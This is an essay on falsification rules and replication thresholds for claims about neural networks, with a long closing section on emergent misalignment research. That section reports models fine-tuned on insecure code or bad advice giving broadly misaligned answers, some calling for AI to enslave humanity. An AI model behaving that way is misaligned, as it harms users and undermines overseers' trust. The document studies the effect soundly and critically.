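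"Accuracy will improve with scale" is so likely to come true that it barely tests a claim of emergence. A usable rule specifies a place on the scaling curve, a direction and an amount, such as a rise of at least 30 points between two particular model sizes. The direction matters because a large fall can also be significant in an ordinary two-sided test, and researchers who haven't committed to a direction can usually think of an explanation for either result.

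The amount should be the smallest effect for which researchers would still stand by their claim. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) shows how to derive it from a theory. Its example is a drug that halves a muscle's force, possibly by making the muscle more acidic. Suppose earlier work shows that a change of about 0.3 pH units would weaken a muscle that much. If the drug changes the pH by less than 0.1, acidity is not a sufficient explanation. The same reasoning works for claims about mechanisms in neural networks. If a circuit is supposed to explain a 50-point jump in accuracy, removing it should lower accuracy by most of those 50 points, and a drop of 5 would count against the explanation.

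The rule also has to allow for sampling error. *How a Prediction Dies* (2026) describes a claim about a society of AI agents that its author gave up under a rule fixed in advance. The rule compared a single estimate with a threshold but set no requirement for the estimate's precision. Intervals calculated afterwards did not change the verdict, but the paper lists the omission as a weakness, since an estimate slightly below a threshold could easily have come out above it.

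A rule with all these parts can still be a poor test. By the standard of severity in *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (Mayo, 2025), a kill criterion is severe if it would usually reject a false claim and rarely reject a true one. It is idle if it would rarely reject either. Researchers can often estimate both probabilities before they train anything.

### When the absence of an effect is evidence

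Suppose a claim predicts a difference of 10 points between two groups of models, scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a researcher trains five models per group. If the difference is real, a standard t-test has only about a 29% chance of detecting it (the test's power). "No significant difference" is then the most likely result whether the claim is true or false, so that result can't refute the claim.

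Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) reports that the words "no effect" appeared in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and that almost all of them based this conclusion on a non-significant result.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Researchers first set an equivalence margin, the range of effects too small to matter, such as 5 points either way. They then test two hypotheses, that the true difference is above +5 and that it is below −5. If they can reject both, each at the 5% level, they can conclude that any difference is negligible. They can reach the same decision by calculating a 90% confidence interval, a range of effects compatible with the data, and checking that all of it lies inside the margin.

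In an example Lakens gives from psychology, a study with about 21 people per group reported that exposure to organic food made people's moral judgments harsher. A replication with 184 people found a difference of 0.03 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers set the margin at 0.384 points, the effect that the original study would have had a one in three chance of detecting. They could reject effects beyond that margin in both directions (p = 0.001 and p = 0.004). The replication is therefore evidence against an effect of that size, which a non-significant result alone would not have been.

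A claim with a direction needs only one side of the test. If researchers claim that accuracy rises by at least 20 points, they only need to check whether the data rule out a rise that large.

| 90% interval for the rise, in points | Evidence of any rise? | Verdict on a claimed rise of at least 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 28 to 44 | Yes | Supported |
| 4 to 12 | Yes | Refuted |
| −6 to 9 | No | Refuted |
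| −10 to 45 | No | Undetermined |

A statistically significant rise of 4 to 12 points refutes this claim, while a non-significant result with an interval from −10 to 45 leaves it open.

Narrower margins require more runs. If two groups have equal true averages, an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence requires about 17/Δ² runs per group, where Δ is the margin divided by the standard deviation between runs. With a standard deviation of 10 points, a margin of 10 takes about 18 runs per group and a margin of 5 takes about 70. When theory offers no guidance, Lakens suggests setting the margin at the smallest effect that the researchers have the resources to detect. This is risky for emergence claims, because a laboratory that can do only a few runs would have to treat quite large effects as negligible.

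### Checks that come before the verdict

An instrument check comes first, because a broken instrument can produce any result. The check needs a tolerance that separates working instruments from broken ones, which researchers can find by trying the check on cases where they know the answer. The check also shouldn't be too strict, because a failed check leaves the claim undetermined, and one that fails too easily can protect a false claim from refutation.

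Negative controls can also mislead. *Negative controls*, a paper on their use in medical statistics, notes that a control may show an effect because of a bias that doesn't affect the main comparison, or show no effect because two biases cancel out. *Negative controls and how to use them* recommends defining the source and expected direction of the bias in advance. For a training experiment, that means working out how a false alarm could arise and building a control that would produce one.

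After the checks, the rule must lead to one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or undetermined. According to Scienceverse, a project on research methods, researchers rarely specify when they would consider a prediction falsified. *Improving Transparency, Falsifiability, and Rigor by Making Hypothesis Tests Machine-Readable* proposes writing each test so precisely that a computer can evaluate it. This standard is useful even for people who never write the program, because a rule has a gap if a computer couldn't choose the verdict from the numbers alone.

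A rule needs more than the two verdicts "supported" and "not supported". In *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, for example, Panossian (2026) had two language models turn psychological theories into small programs, to test whether a more explicit format would make their programs more alike. The trial had two stages of 320 requests each. Support required 27 criteria to pass under two methods of analysis in both stages, and only 19 of the 108 evaluations passed, so the verdict was "not supported". That verdict covered two different situations. On one main measure, the scores were between 0.47 and 0.52, which is chance level and far below the required 0.80. On the other, the second stage showed an improvement, but its size depended heavily on the method of analysis, and the plan did not specify which method to believe.

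The second stage also failed one of its 13 validity checks because a local program timed out and three steps of the analysis had to be rerun. The data were complete and unaffected, but the software labelled the stage invalid, and Panossian had to explain why the stage still received a verdict. A validity check should cover only faults that could change the result.

### A language model that learned a rule and lost it

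In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) studied an ability that disappeared during training. They trained 11.5-million-parameter language models on web text. One model learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she". It got 94% of such test items right by step 925 but almost none by step 3,500, although the training text still contained evidence for this grammatical rule. Models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, kept the rule. Li and Sreedhar proposed that a grammatical rule survives if the text supports it often enough.

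They trained 83 models, with three seeds in each condition, in about 36 hours on one graphics chip. They have not yet examined 18 of the models, which they are saving for a replication. Before reading the results, they wrote down 42 predictions, of which 22 passed and 12 failed. The other 8 could not be scored because the instrument or the experiment had failed a check. Seven groups of predictions each had a falsifier, a result that would refute the idea behind the group, and two of these results occurred.

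The paper kept to its rules even when this meant giving up a success. One prediction failed by 0.008. Another experiment changed "she" to "he" after girls' names in the stories, at three different rates. At the middle rate all three models lost the rule, as predicted. But two of them also got worse at choosing between "a" and "an", which the change should not have affected, so the paper did not score the prediction.

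One of the falsifiers that was not triggered tested very little. It was for the theory that a model keeps a rule if the training text supports the rule often enough relative to a competing habit, such as writing "he" by default. For each of six families of test items, a program counted how often the training text supported the rule and how often it supported the habit. Li and Sreedhar predicted that, on web text, rules with a higher ratio of the first count to the second would end with higher accuracy, and that the two gender rules, which the models lost, would have the lowest ratios.

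Both predictions failed. The correlation between ratio and accuracy was +0.8 in one of the three web conditions and −0.5 in the other two, and some rules that the models kept had lower ratios than the gender rules. But the falsifier would be met only if, in some condition, the models lost the two rules with the highest ratios and kept the two with the lowest, which is almost the exact reverse of what the theory predicted. If the ratio had nothing to do with which rules were lost, the two lost rules would be the top two of six only one time in 15, so the falsifier would fail to refute the theory about 93% of the time in any one condition.

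Li and Sreedhar conclude that the results refute the quantitative form of the idea but not the qualitative one. The counting program may also be at fault, since they later found that it had counted no events for girls' names in the web text. A simpler count, tried afterwards, did put the gender rules lowest, and they plan to test it on the models they have not examined. If they had first checked the original program against a hand-counted sample of web text, they could have found the fault before it decided the outcome of two predictions.

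A better falsifier concerned whether a lost rule could be recovered. If the amount of support decides whether a rule survives, adding supporting sentences to the web text should bring the lost rule back. The idea would fail if fewer than two of three models recovered the rule both at the level of support found in TinyStories and at three times that level. No model recovered it at either level, so the idea failed this test. One objection was that about a third of the added sentences came after the models had lost the rule. Li and Sreedhar wrote down a new prediction, moved all the sentences to the earlier part of training, and again saw no recovery. They now claim that removing support destroys a rule but restoring support does not bring it back. Lakatos approved of this kind of revision, because they tested the objection instead of just accepting it.

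The other falsifier that was triggered concerned the mechanism. Li and Sreedhar thought that the models had retained the pronoun rule but that a growing preference for "he" had overridden it. They tracked this with a margin, the average difference between the log-probabilities of "she" and "he" after a girl's name. They predicted whether each run's margin would end above or below zero, assuming that all nine web models would end below 50% accuracy. One ended at 77%, which triggered the falsifier.

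They kept a narrower form of the displacement account, in which the margin crosses zero as the model stops following the rule. In the two runs where the margin passed its instrument check, the crossing came within 100 steps of the collapse, as they had predicted. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because accuracy counts how often the model prefers "she" to "he" and the margin averages the strength of that preference, so the two were unlikely to move far apart under any mechanism. Authors may reasonably narrow a claim, but the new version then needs a test that it could fail.

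### Forecasting when induction heads form

After a text mentions Maria Lopez once, a language model can predict "Lopez" when "Maria" appears again. Transformers do this with two attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another. A previous-token head records at each token which token came before it. An induction head in a later layer then finds the token that came after the earlier "Maria" and copies it.

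These heads form abruptly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how Olsson and colleagues (2022) saw them appear between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, as the models became sharply better at using earlier text. To test whether the heads caused this improvement, the researchers altered the network so that the whole circuit could form in one layer. One-layer models, which otherwise lack the improvement, then showed it, and deeper models showed it earlier.

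A sudden change in the training data doesn't seem to be the trigger. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that examples promoting induction heads are spread evenly through training, and that the heads kept developing even when researchers hid 95% of the examples in the critical period. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a small model by 19 quantities. The heads emerged in much the same way when researchers held all but three of these at zero. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), by Aoyama and Wilcox, relates the timing to training settings and properties of the text, which gives the same forecast for every seed.

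Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to forecast when each seed's model would learn to copy repeated sequences. He trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the seed, and they learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token head reached a set strength about 975 steps before a model learned to copy. The models reached that strength in almost the same order as they later learned to copy (rank correlation 0.977).

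Howe had planned to compare this signal with the ordinary training loss by correlation alone. The loss had exactly the same correlation, but it typically gave only 50 steps of warning, so it was detecting the change as it happened rather than forecasting it. Correlation couldn't show that difference, so Howe reported the comparison as failed and included warning time in later ones.

He then fixed the rule that the model should learn to copy between 825 and 1,125 steps after the previous-token head passes the threshold. This interval spans 300 steps, while the original runs spanned 1,750, so the forecast was risky in Meehl's sense. In a blind test on ten runs of a wider network with less repetition in its training text, all ten fell inside the interval. In a second blind test, with a new artificial language, nine of ten did. Howe's requirement of seven out of ten in the first test was lenient,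 because an interval that really covers only half of all runs would pass 17% of the time. Such an interval would cover all ten runs only once in about a thousand tests.

The rule depended on the training settings. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size (the number of examples per update) made the delay about 2.3 times as long. The results met Howe's kill criterion for the idea that one of the two settings alone controls the delay. Looking back over 80 runs, he noticed that the alarm usually came about 84% of the way to the event. He used this to set a new interval for the event, from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time, and the event fell within it in all five runs he tested with a new learning rate.

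This third test was easier to pass. For an alarm at step 5,500, the new interval runs from about 6,100 to 7,480. It is more than four times as wide as the old one and covers essentially the full range of the 80 earlier runs. The five new results clustered between 1.16 and 1.23, and a narrower interval would have made the success more informative.

The study also shows how a negative control can be too easy. Howe trained ten models on text without repetition, where copying is useless, and five with a single layer, where an induction head can't form. None set off the alarm. But a previous-token head had no use in that language except in copying, so nothing in training favored forming one in models that couldn't learn to copy.

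He therefore designed a language to make his own rule fail. The next token in this language depended on the previous one in a way that made a previous-token head useful for ordinary prediction. He trained ten models on it under conditions that prevented copying from emerging, and the rule gave a false alarm in all ten. A combined rule, which also required early signs of copying, gave no false alarms in these runs and typically gave 1,900 steps of warning in runs where copying did emerge. He reported that two earlier versions of the language had not worked as tests.

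Three other kill criteria fired in Howe's analysis of 466 grokking runs:

- On some arithmetic tasks, no forecasting method kept false alarms at or below 5%. Networks that would never generalise gave stronger signs of progress than networks that would.
- Alarm thresholds fitted to arithmetic failed on handwritten digits, and the reverse.
- A promising signal that had appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning raised false alarms on new runs. It had mostly been detecting the experimental interventions that changed the timing of grokking.

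All 118 language-model runs in the study were small enough to train on one graphics card, and they covered a single ability with a known precursor. For most abilities, nobody knows of a precursor, and no developer keeps a set of large models in which the ability is blocked.

### Sixty-four networks without a verdict

Opus and Lu (2026), in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, borrowed an idea from the physics of disordered magnets. They trained 64 small networks on addition modulo 113, in four groups of 16. Networks in the same group differed only by seed. They wanted to know whether the distribution of similarities between pairs of networks changes when the networks grok, for example by splitting into clusters. They measured this with Hartigan's dip test, a test for whether a distribution has more than one peak.

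Before collecting any data, they realized that one of their measures could not test the claim. They had planned to compare how often two networks give the same answer, but two networks that each get at least 99% of the answers right must agree on at least 98%, whatever their weights. They switched to comparing the weights directly.

To compare the networks, the researchers first had to align their units, because two networks can compute the same thing with their units in a different order. The plan required each similarity to agree between 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic to within one part in a million. In the only group with enough grokked networks to analyse, all 120 pairs failed this check, so the registered verdict was "undetermined".

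The failed check is weak evidence about the similarities, because its tolerance was unrealistically tight. In a sum over 227,313 weights, ordinary rounding in 32-bit arithmetic produces errors very roughly 57 times the permitted size. Once Opus and Lu understood this, they kept the original verdict and reported a looser check separately as exploratory work.

A later audit found a much worse fault that the check had missed. The program that aligned the networks reordered their weights but not all of the associated constants, called biases, so it changed what the networks computed. A separate test had seemed to show that the alignment worked because it scrambled a network and then restored it perfectly, but it used the same faulty code for both steps. Comparing a network's outputs before and after reordering would have exposed the error.

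Several planned controls were also missing. Opus and Lu had trained 16 networks on random answers, which can't be grokked, to see whether long training alone changes the similarities, but they never made the comparison at matching points in training. They also skipped the planned calculation of the dip test's power. When they did it afterwards, the test had no power to detect the small changes they simulated. In the real data, the 95% interval for the change ran from −0.017 to 0.034, which includes zero. Because the test lacked power and there was no equivalence margin, this result was not evidence that the distribution had stayed the same.

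The spread of the similarities had grown about 5.6-fold, which a different test could easily detect. But that figure also came from the faulty alignment, so the original question remains unanswered. The 64 runs took under four hours on one desktop computer. A trial of the analysis on simulated data would have revealed both the impossible tolerance and the test's lack of power.

### A complete rule for an invented claim

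Suppose a team believes that the ability to spell words backwards emerges in its small language models between 6 and 12 million parameters. The team claims that the ability emerges sharply, so it needs to put a number on the rise in performance over that doubling. Its rule could look like this.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | When models grow from 6 to 12 million parameters, with the same training text and settings, the average letter score rises by at least 30 points. |
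| Letter score | Each model spells 1,000 seven-letter words backwards. No word repeats a letter, and none appears backwards in the training text. We count the letters in the right place and rescale the result so that copying the word unchanged scores 0 and a perfect answer scores 100. |
| Runs | We train 60 models at each size with new seeds and report every score. |
| Instrument checks | The scoring program must give 100 to a script that reverses words and 0 to a script that copies them. Ten models of 12 million parameters, trained on ten times as many backwards words, must average at least 90. |
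| Negative controls | We train 20 models of 12 million parameters on the same text, but with the letters of every backwards word in random order. No more than one may score above 10. |
| Undetermined | If a check or control fails, we give no verdict, and we repeat the study with new seeds after fixing the fault. We also give no verdict if the 90% interval for the rise includes 30. |
| Refuted | The whole interval lies below 30. We will then withdraw the claim, even if the rise is statistically significant. |
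| Supported | The whole interval lies above 30. |

The letter score gives partial credit, so a jump can't come from requiring the whole word to be right. The extra training in the instrument check shows that models of this size can show the ability on this measure if they have it. The negative controls learn the task's format and which letters to use, so they are a stricter test than models that have never seen the task. If the controls score well, they must have learned the correct order from somewhere else.

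Before training the models, the team can work out how likely the rule is to give each verdict. Scores vary most between seeds if every run scores either 0 or 100. In that worst case, the chances are roughly as follows, assuming all the checks pass.

| True average at 6 million, then at 12 million | True rise | Refuted | Undetermined | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, then 50 | 0 | 96% | 4% | under 1% |
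| 45, then 55 | 10 | 74% | 26% | under 1% |
| 35, then 65 | 30 | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 20, then 65 | 45 | under 1% | 46% | 54% |
| 10, then 70 | 60 | under 1% | 1% | 99% |

The rule is a severe test of a claim that mistakes a flat or slowly rising curve for a sharp one, and it would reject a true claim at most about 5% of the time. With five seeds per size, the interval would be about 100 points wide in the worst case, and the test would usually reach no verdict even on a flat curve. The full plan needs 150 training runs, which would take about 65 hours on one graphics chip if each run took as long as those in *Natural Ungrokking*. A team that expects a rise of only 45 points should plan for more seeds or accept that the study may well end without a verdict.

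## When a finding counts as replicated: emergent misalignment

A kill criterion settles what one team will conclude from its own data. Teams that repeat the work with different models, data and scoring also need a rule for deciding whether the finding has held up. One 2026 paper on emergent misalignment found a consistent effect in two of twelve models with one set of training data, and in all twelve with another.

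### The original experiment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models that already behaved well as assistants. In each of the 6,000 training examples, a user asks for Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without saying so. The researchers trained several copies of their main model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, with different seeds. They also tested open models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

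They then asked the models questions unrelated to code. A second language model, the judge, gave each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment with human values and one for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence. The coherence threshold kept gibberish out of the count.

According to a Japanese press summary from Nature Asia, the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, including some that called for AI to enslave humanity. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

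The 20% comes from eight questions the researchers selected after seeing the answers. On 48 preregistered questions, the rate was 6%. The lower figure is the better estimate of how often the model misbehaves on a new question.

In one control, copies of the model trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause misalignment. In the other, the assistant gave the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a security course. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, calls this the control that defines the phenomenon, because the code is nearly identical and the misalignment largely disappears. This result suggests that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the code.

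### What one case can prove

The full title of the 2025 paper says that narrow fine-tuning "can produce" broadly misaligned models. This is an existence claim. It requires the effect in at least one model, so one solid case is enough to support it and no number of unaffected models can refute it. A critic would have to show that the effect in GPT-4o was an artifact, for example by getting the same misaligned answers from copies trained on secure code.

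A generality claim is about how widespread the effect is. To be testable, it has to specify the share of models affected, the families they come from and the training data. "Fine-tuning on insecure code makes most open-weight chat models misaligned" could be refuted by testing a dozen models. "Language models become misaligned when trained on narrow harmful data" doesn't specify a share, so two affected models out of twelve could count for it or against it.

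### Repeating the experiment and repeating the idea

An exact replication uses the original materials and procedure as closely as possible, while a conceptual replication tests the same idea by other means, such as different training data. If an exact replication fails, either the original result or the new attempt is wrong. When a conceptual replication fails, the original result may still be right but apply more narrowly than people thought.

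At least three other groups have reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) is the closest to an exact replication. On the eight original questions, a copy of GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 7.5% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a copy trained on secure code. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) used the original datasets and questions with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. In all four, the average alignment score was 21 to 52 points lower after training on insecure code than on secure code.

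Part of the change in such models may not come from the code's insecurity. Qwen3-235B scored 93.1 before fine-tuning, 82.1 after training on secure code and 61.0 after training on insecure code. Someone who compared only the first and last scores would have attributed a drop of 32 points to the insecurity, instead of 21.

The third group, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, kept the original coding requests in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* but had GPT-4o write new secure and insecure answers, and trained with three seeds. They also ran conceptual replications, generating 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers to each. Training on the incorrect answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned in every field, and training on the correct ones did not. The effect also appeared in a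 reasoning model, o3-mini, when they used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers, so it does not require the model to imitate text written by another misbehaving model.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested a Gemini model without training it. They put eight examples of harmful financial or sports advice into the prompt, then asked unrelated questions. When the examples appeared as the assistant's own earlier answers, the rate of misaligned answers was 30 to 32 percentage points higher than when the same text appeared as documents to consult. The gap appeared with all ten sets of examples. Several other models showed no gap, but this is little evidence for or against the original claim, which concerned fine-tuning.

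A prediction should also state how large an effect would count as a replication. The 7.5% that Schreiber and Goldstein found in GPT-4o is far above their control but less than half of the original 20%. It would pass a threshold of "clearly more than after secure code" but fail one of "at least half the original rate". Scoring alone can produce a difference of this size. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored identical outputs with different judges and slightly different rules for answers exactly on the cut-off, and the rate of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A rate threshold is therefore usable only if it also specifies the judge, its instructions and the cut-offs.

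### Two models out of twelve, or four

Schreiber and Goldstein's main experiment tested how general emergent misalignment is. They fine-tuned 12 open-weight models from four families, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, separately on secure and insecure code. Eleven of the models have results from two seeds, and one has results from a single seed. Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10. The effect for a given seed is the average score after secure code minus the average after insecure code, so a positive number means the insecure code did more harm.

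The table shows the five models with a significant positive effect on at least one seed.

| Model | First seed | Second seed | Published verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) | Consistent |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 (p < 0.001) | +1.21 (p < 0.001) | Consistent |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) | Inconsistent |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) | Inconsistent |
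| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) | Inconsistent |

Schreiber and Goldstein called the effect consistent if it was significant on both seeds. Their headline result was that 2 of 12 models (17%) met this criterion. Llama-3.1-70B missed it by 0.001, although its average effect, about 1.5 points, was larger than that of Qwen3-235B, which met it.

Other reasonable rules give other headlines from the same numbers.

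| Rule for counting a model as affected | Models out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Effect of at least 2 points on both seeds | 1 |
| Significant on both seeds (the published rule) | 2 |
| Significant on both seeds in a one-sided test | 3 |
| Effect of at least 1 point on both seeds | 3 |
| Effect of at least 0.9 points on both seeds | 4 |
| Significant on at least one seed | 5 |

The two rules that give 3 pick different models. The one-sided test, which is legitimate for a directional claim, adds Llama-3.1-70B to the published two. The one-point rule instead adds DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and excludes Llama-3.1-70B, which misses the threshold by a hundredth of a point. Nobody should choose among these rules after seeing the table, because they could then pick whichever rule gives the result they want.

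If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, both will detect it only 64% of the time, so requiring significance on both seeds would also miss about a third of the affected models. The first-seed result for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base could be such a miss. Its p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.7 to +3.4, which includes both zero and an effect three times that of Qwen3-235B, so the result is undetermined rather than negative under the three-verdict scheme. The p-values also don't account for variation between training runs.

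Schreiber and Goldstein published every effect and p-value, so others can redo the count. They also tried scoring by the share of misaligned answers instead of the average, and got the same two models.

Even under the loosest rule, the effect of insecure code replicated in fewer than half of the twelve models. Six models showed no significant harm on either seed.

### The training data matter as much as the model

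Schreiber and Goldstein then fine-tuned the 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became significantly more misaligned. They warn that this is an easier test to pass, because a benchmark about harm and safety overlaps with medical recklessness. On a separate test of truthfulness, 7 of the 12 got worse. They also cite earlier work in which the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 gave no misaligned answers after fine-tuning on insecure code, but about 42% of its answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on medical data.

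Results from the same model can therefore count against a generality claim about insecure code and for one about harmful data in general. Schreiber and Goldstein classed Llama-3.3-70B as unaffected in their experiment with insecure code, where its effects were +0.33 and −0.37. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports it as the second most susceptible of eight open-weight models.

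Domingues and colleagues trained each of the eight models on 13 datasets, including insecure code, wrong financial advice and flattery. They tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and left out test items on the same subject as the training data, which removes much of the overlap between the two. For each behaviour they measured how far the rate had risen as a fraction of the largest possible rise, then averaged over behaviours and datasets. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the worst possible outcome.

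The scores ran from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Seven of the eight models would count as susceptible at a threshold of 0.05, five at 0.2, and two at 0.3. Control models trained on good answers to the same prompts stayed near zero. But each combination had only one seed, and Ministral lost nearly 7 points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may come from damage to the model.

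On the eight questions from the original study, insecure code gave a rate of 0.00, averaged over the eight models. The largest of these models has 70 billion parameters, so this agrees with Schreiber and Goldstein, who found consistent effects only above 200 billion. They report a correlation of 0.67 between size and effect, but caution that a couple of very large models may account for it. Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relationship with size, but they had no models above 200 billion parameters.

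Other results do not fit a size limit. The original study found the effect in a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Coder, which was not among Schreiber and Goldstein's twelve. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, trained that model and three others of 27 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code. A judge gave their answers to ordinary chat prompts an average of 28 out of 100 for "evilness", compared with 50 for models that were simply told to be evil. That comparison did not include models trained on secure code.

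The form of the training data also affects how much misalignment appears. Li and colleagues rewrote datasets in a different format but kept the content, for instance by turning medical advice into the output of a Python function. This cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment carries over well from one subject to another but much less from one kind of task to another, such as from tutoring to writing critiques. A generality claim that specifies only the subject of the training data therefore omits a factor that can halve the rate of misaligned answers.

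*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about the reversal of emergent misalignment, though the question in its title is whether the effect is robust at all. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first round made the model misaligned, as expected. Forty safe examples then seemed to reverse this, and the model stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again.

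The apparent lasting cure was thus an artifact, but the misalignment was not. Rao and colleagues conclude that existing demonstrations may overstate how robust the effect is, but add that this does not imply the effect is absent. Their evidence comes from a single model, but it is still a good reason to check answer lengths in other reports of quick cures, such as Wang and colleagues' finding that 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment in GPT-4o.

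### When the replication is at fault

The near-zero score of Qwen3.8-27B could mean that this model resists emergent misalignment, or that the fine-tuning changed the model too little to show the effect. Like most groups, Domingues and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only small additions to the network. In this model, the additions reached the attention components in only 16 of the 64 layers, because the other 48 use a different design. The additions trained properly and were active during testing, but Domingues and colleagues think their limited reach may explain the result.

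An obvious instrument check is whether the model has learned the narrow task. If a model trained on insecure code still writes secure code, its good behaviour elsewhere is no evidence against the claim. But a model can pass this check and still give a misleading null result if training stops too early, as Schreiber and Goldstein's checkpoints show. After 8 of the 40 training steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of what it would learn about writing insecure code, and its alignment had not significantly worsened. By the end of training, it was the most strongly affected of the twelve models.

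Lowering the learning rate has a similar effect. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o at 3% of the default rate, the model kept 97.7% of the task performance but showed 76.5% less misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that misalignment mostly increases as the loss on the training data falls. A replication therefore has to match the amount of training as well as the data.

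Schreiber and Goldstein conclude, more reassuringly, that emergent misalignment is an avoidable product of overtraining. Their evidence supports this for strongly affected models such as DeepSeek-V3.1, where the harm clearly appears late in training. The evidence is weaker for other models, because they called a checkpoint safe if the difference between secure and insecure training was not statistically significant. By that standard, the fully trained Llama-3.1-70B from the first seed is safe, with an effect of 0.99 points. An equivalence test would be a better basis for telling developers when to stop training.

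The wrong measure can also hide an effect. In the experiments by Domingues and colleagues, the insecure-code models that scored 0.00 on the original eight questions had become noticeably more discriminatory, with a shift of 0.18.

A successful replication can also be misleading. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two odd but harmless datasets. It gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% of the time after training on text with scatological themes. Some researchers count this as emergent misalignment in its own right. But if the claim is that harmful training data cause the effect, a rate of about 5% in a small model may show only that unusual data weaken its earlier safety training. A harmless but strange dataset would be a better negative control for this than secure code, which is not unusual.

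### Evidence from inside the models

Some researchers have looked for the cause in the network's internal activity, which provides a different kind of evidence from counting bad answers. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into many features. Out of 2.1 million features, they found ten that strongly influence misalignment. The most effective one, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to text in the voice of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned copies suppressed them. The suppression is more informative because they had selected the features partly for their power to cause misalignment.

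Nadaf did something similar in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Before any fine-tuning, he identified a small set of directions in the model's activity that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one. Blocking these directions during harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero over three seeds, while blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the identified directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. However, blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the result does not show that the broad effect can be removed on its own.

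These experiments make it very unlikely that the effect comes only from how the answers were scored. Another generality claim is that the same mechanism operates everywhere, and Li and colleagues found evidence against it. The direction associated with misalignment was similar in models trained on medical and on financial advice, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 would mean identical directions). The similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was about zero. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the model's own direction reduced it to 1.3%.

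### A threshold for the original claim

Betley and colleagues could have published a replication threshold along with their result. With illustrative numbers, it could have read:

> We claim that fine-tuning GPT-4o on our 6,000 examples of insecure code makes it misaligned on unrelated questions. We will call this replicated when two outside teams have each used our data and our eight questions and found an average alignment score at least 5 points lower, out of 100, than in copies trained on secure code, with the same judge scoring both. We will say that insecure code has this effect on open-weight models in general if more than half of at least 12 models, from four or more families, show it. A model shows the effect if its average score over five seeds is at least 10 points lower than after training on secure code. Claims about other training data need their own count. A failure to find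 the effect counts against us only if the model was trained on all the examples at our learning rate and then wrote insecure code in at least 80% of new tasks. If two such attempts with GPT-4o both find a difference below 2 points, we will withdraw our claim about GPT-4o.

The 5-point threshold is based on the original result. If a fifth of the answers score below 30 and the rest score about 95, the average falls by at least 13 points, so an effect less than half that size could still meet the threshold. How the researchers chose the eight questions does not bias a replication, because the new answers played no part in the choice.

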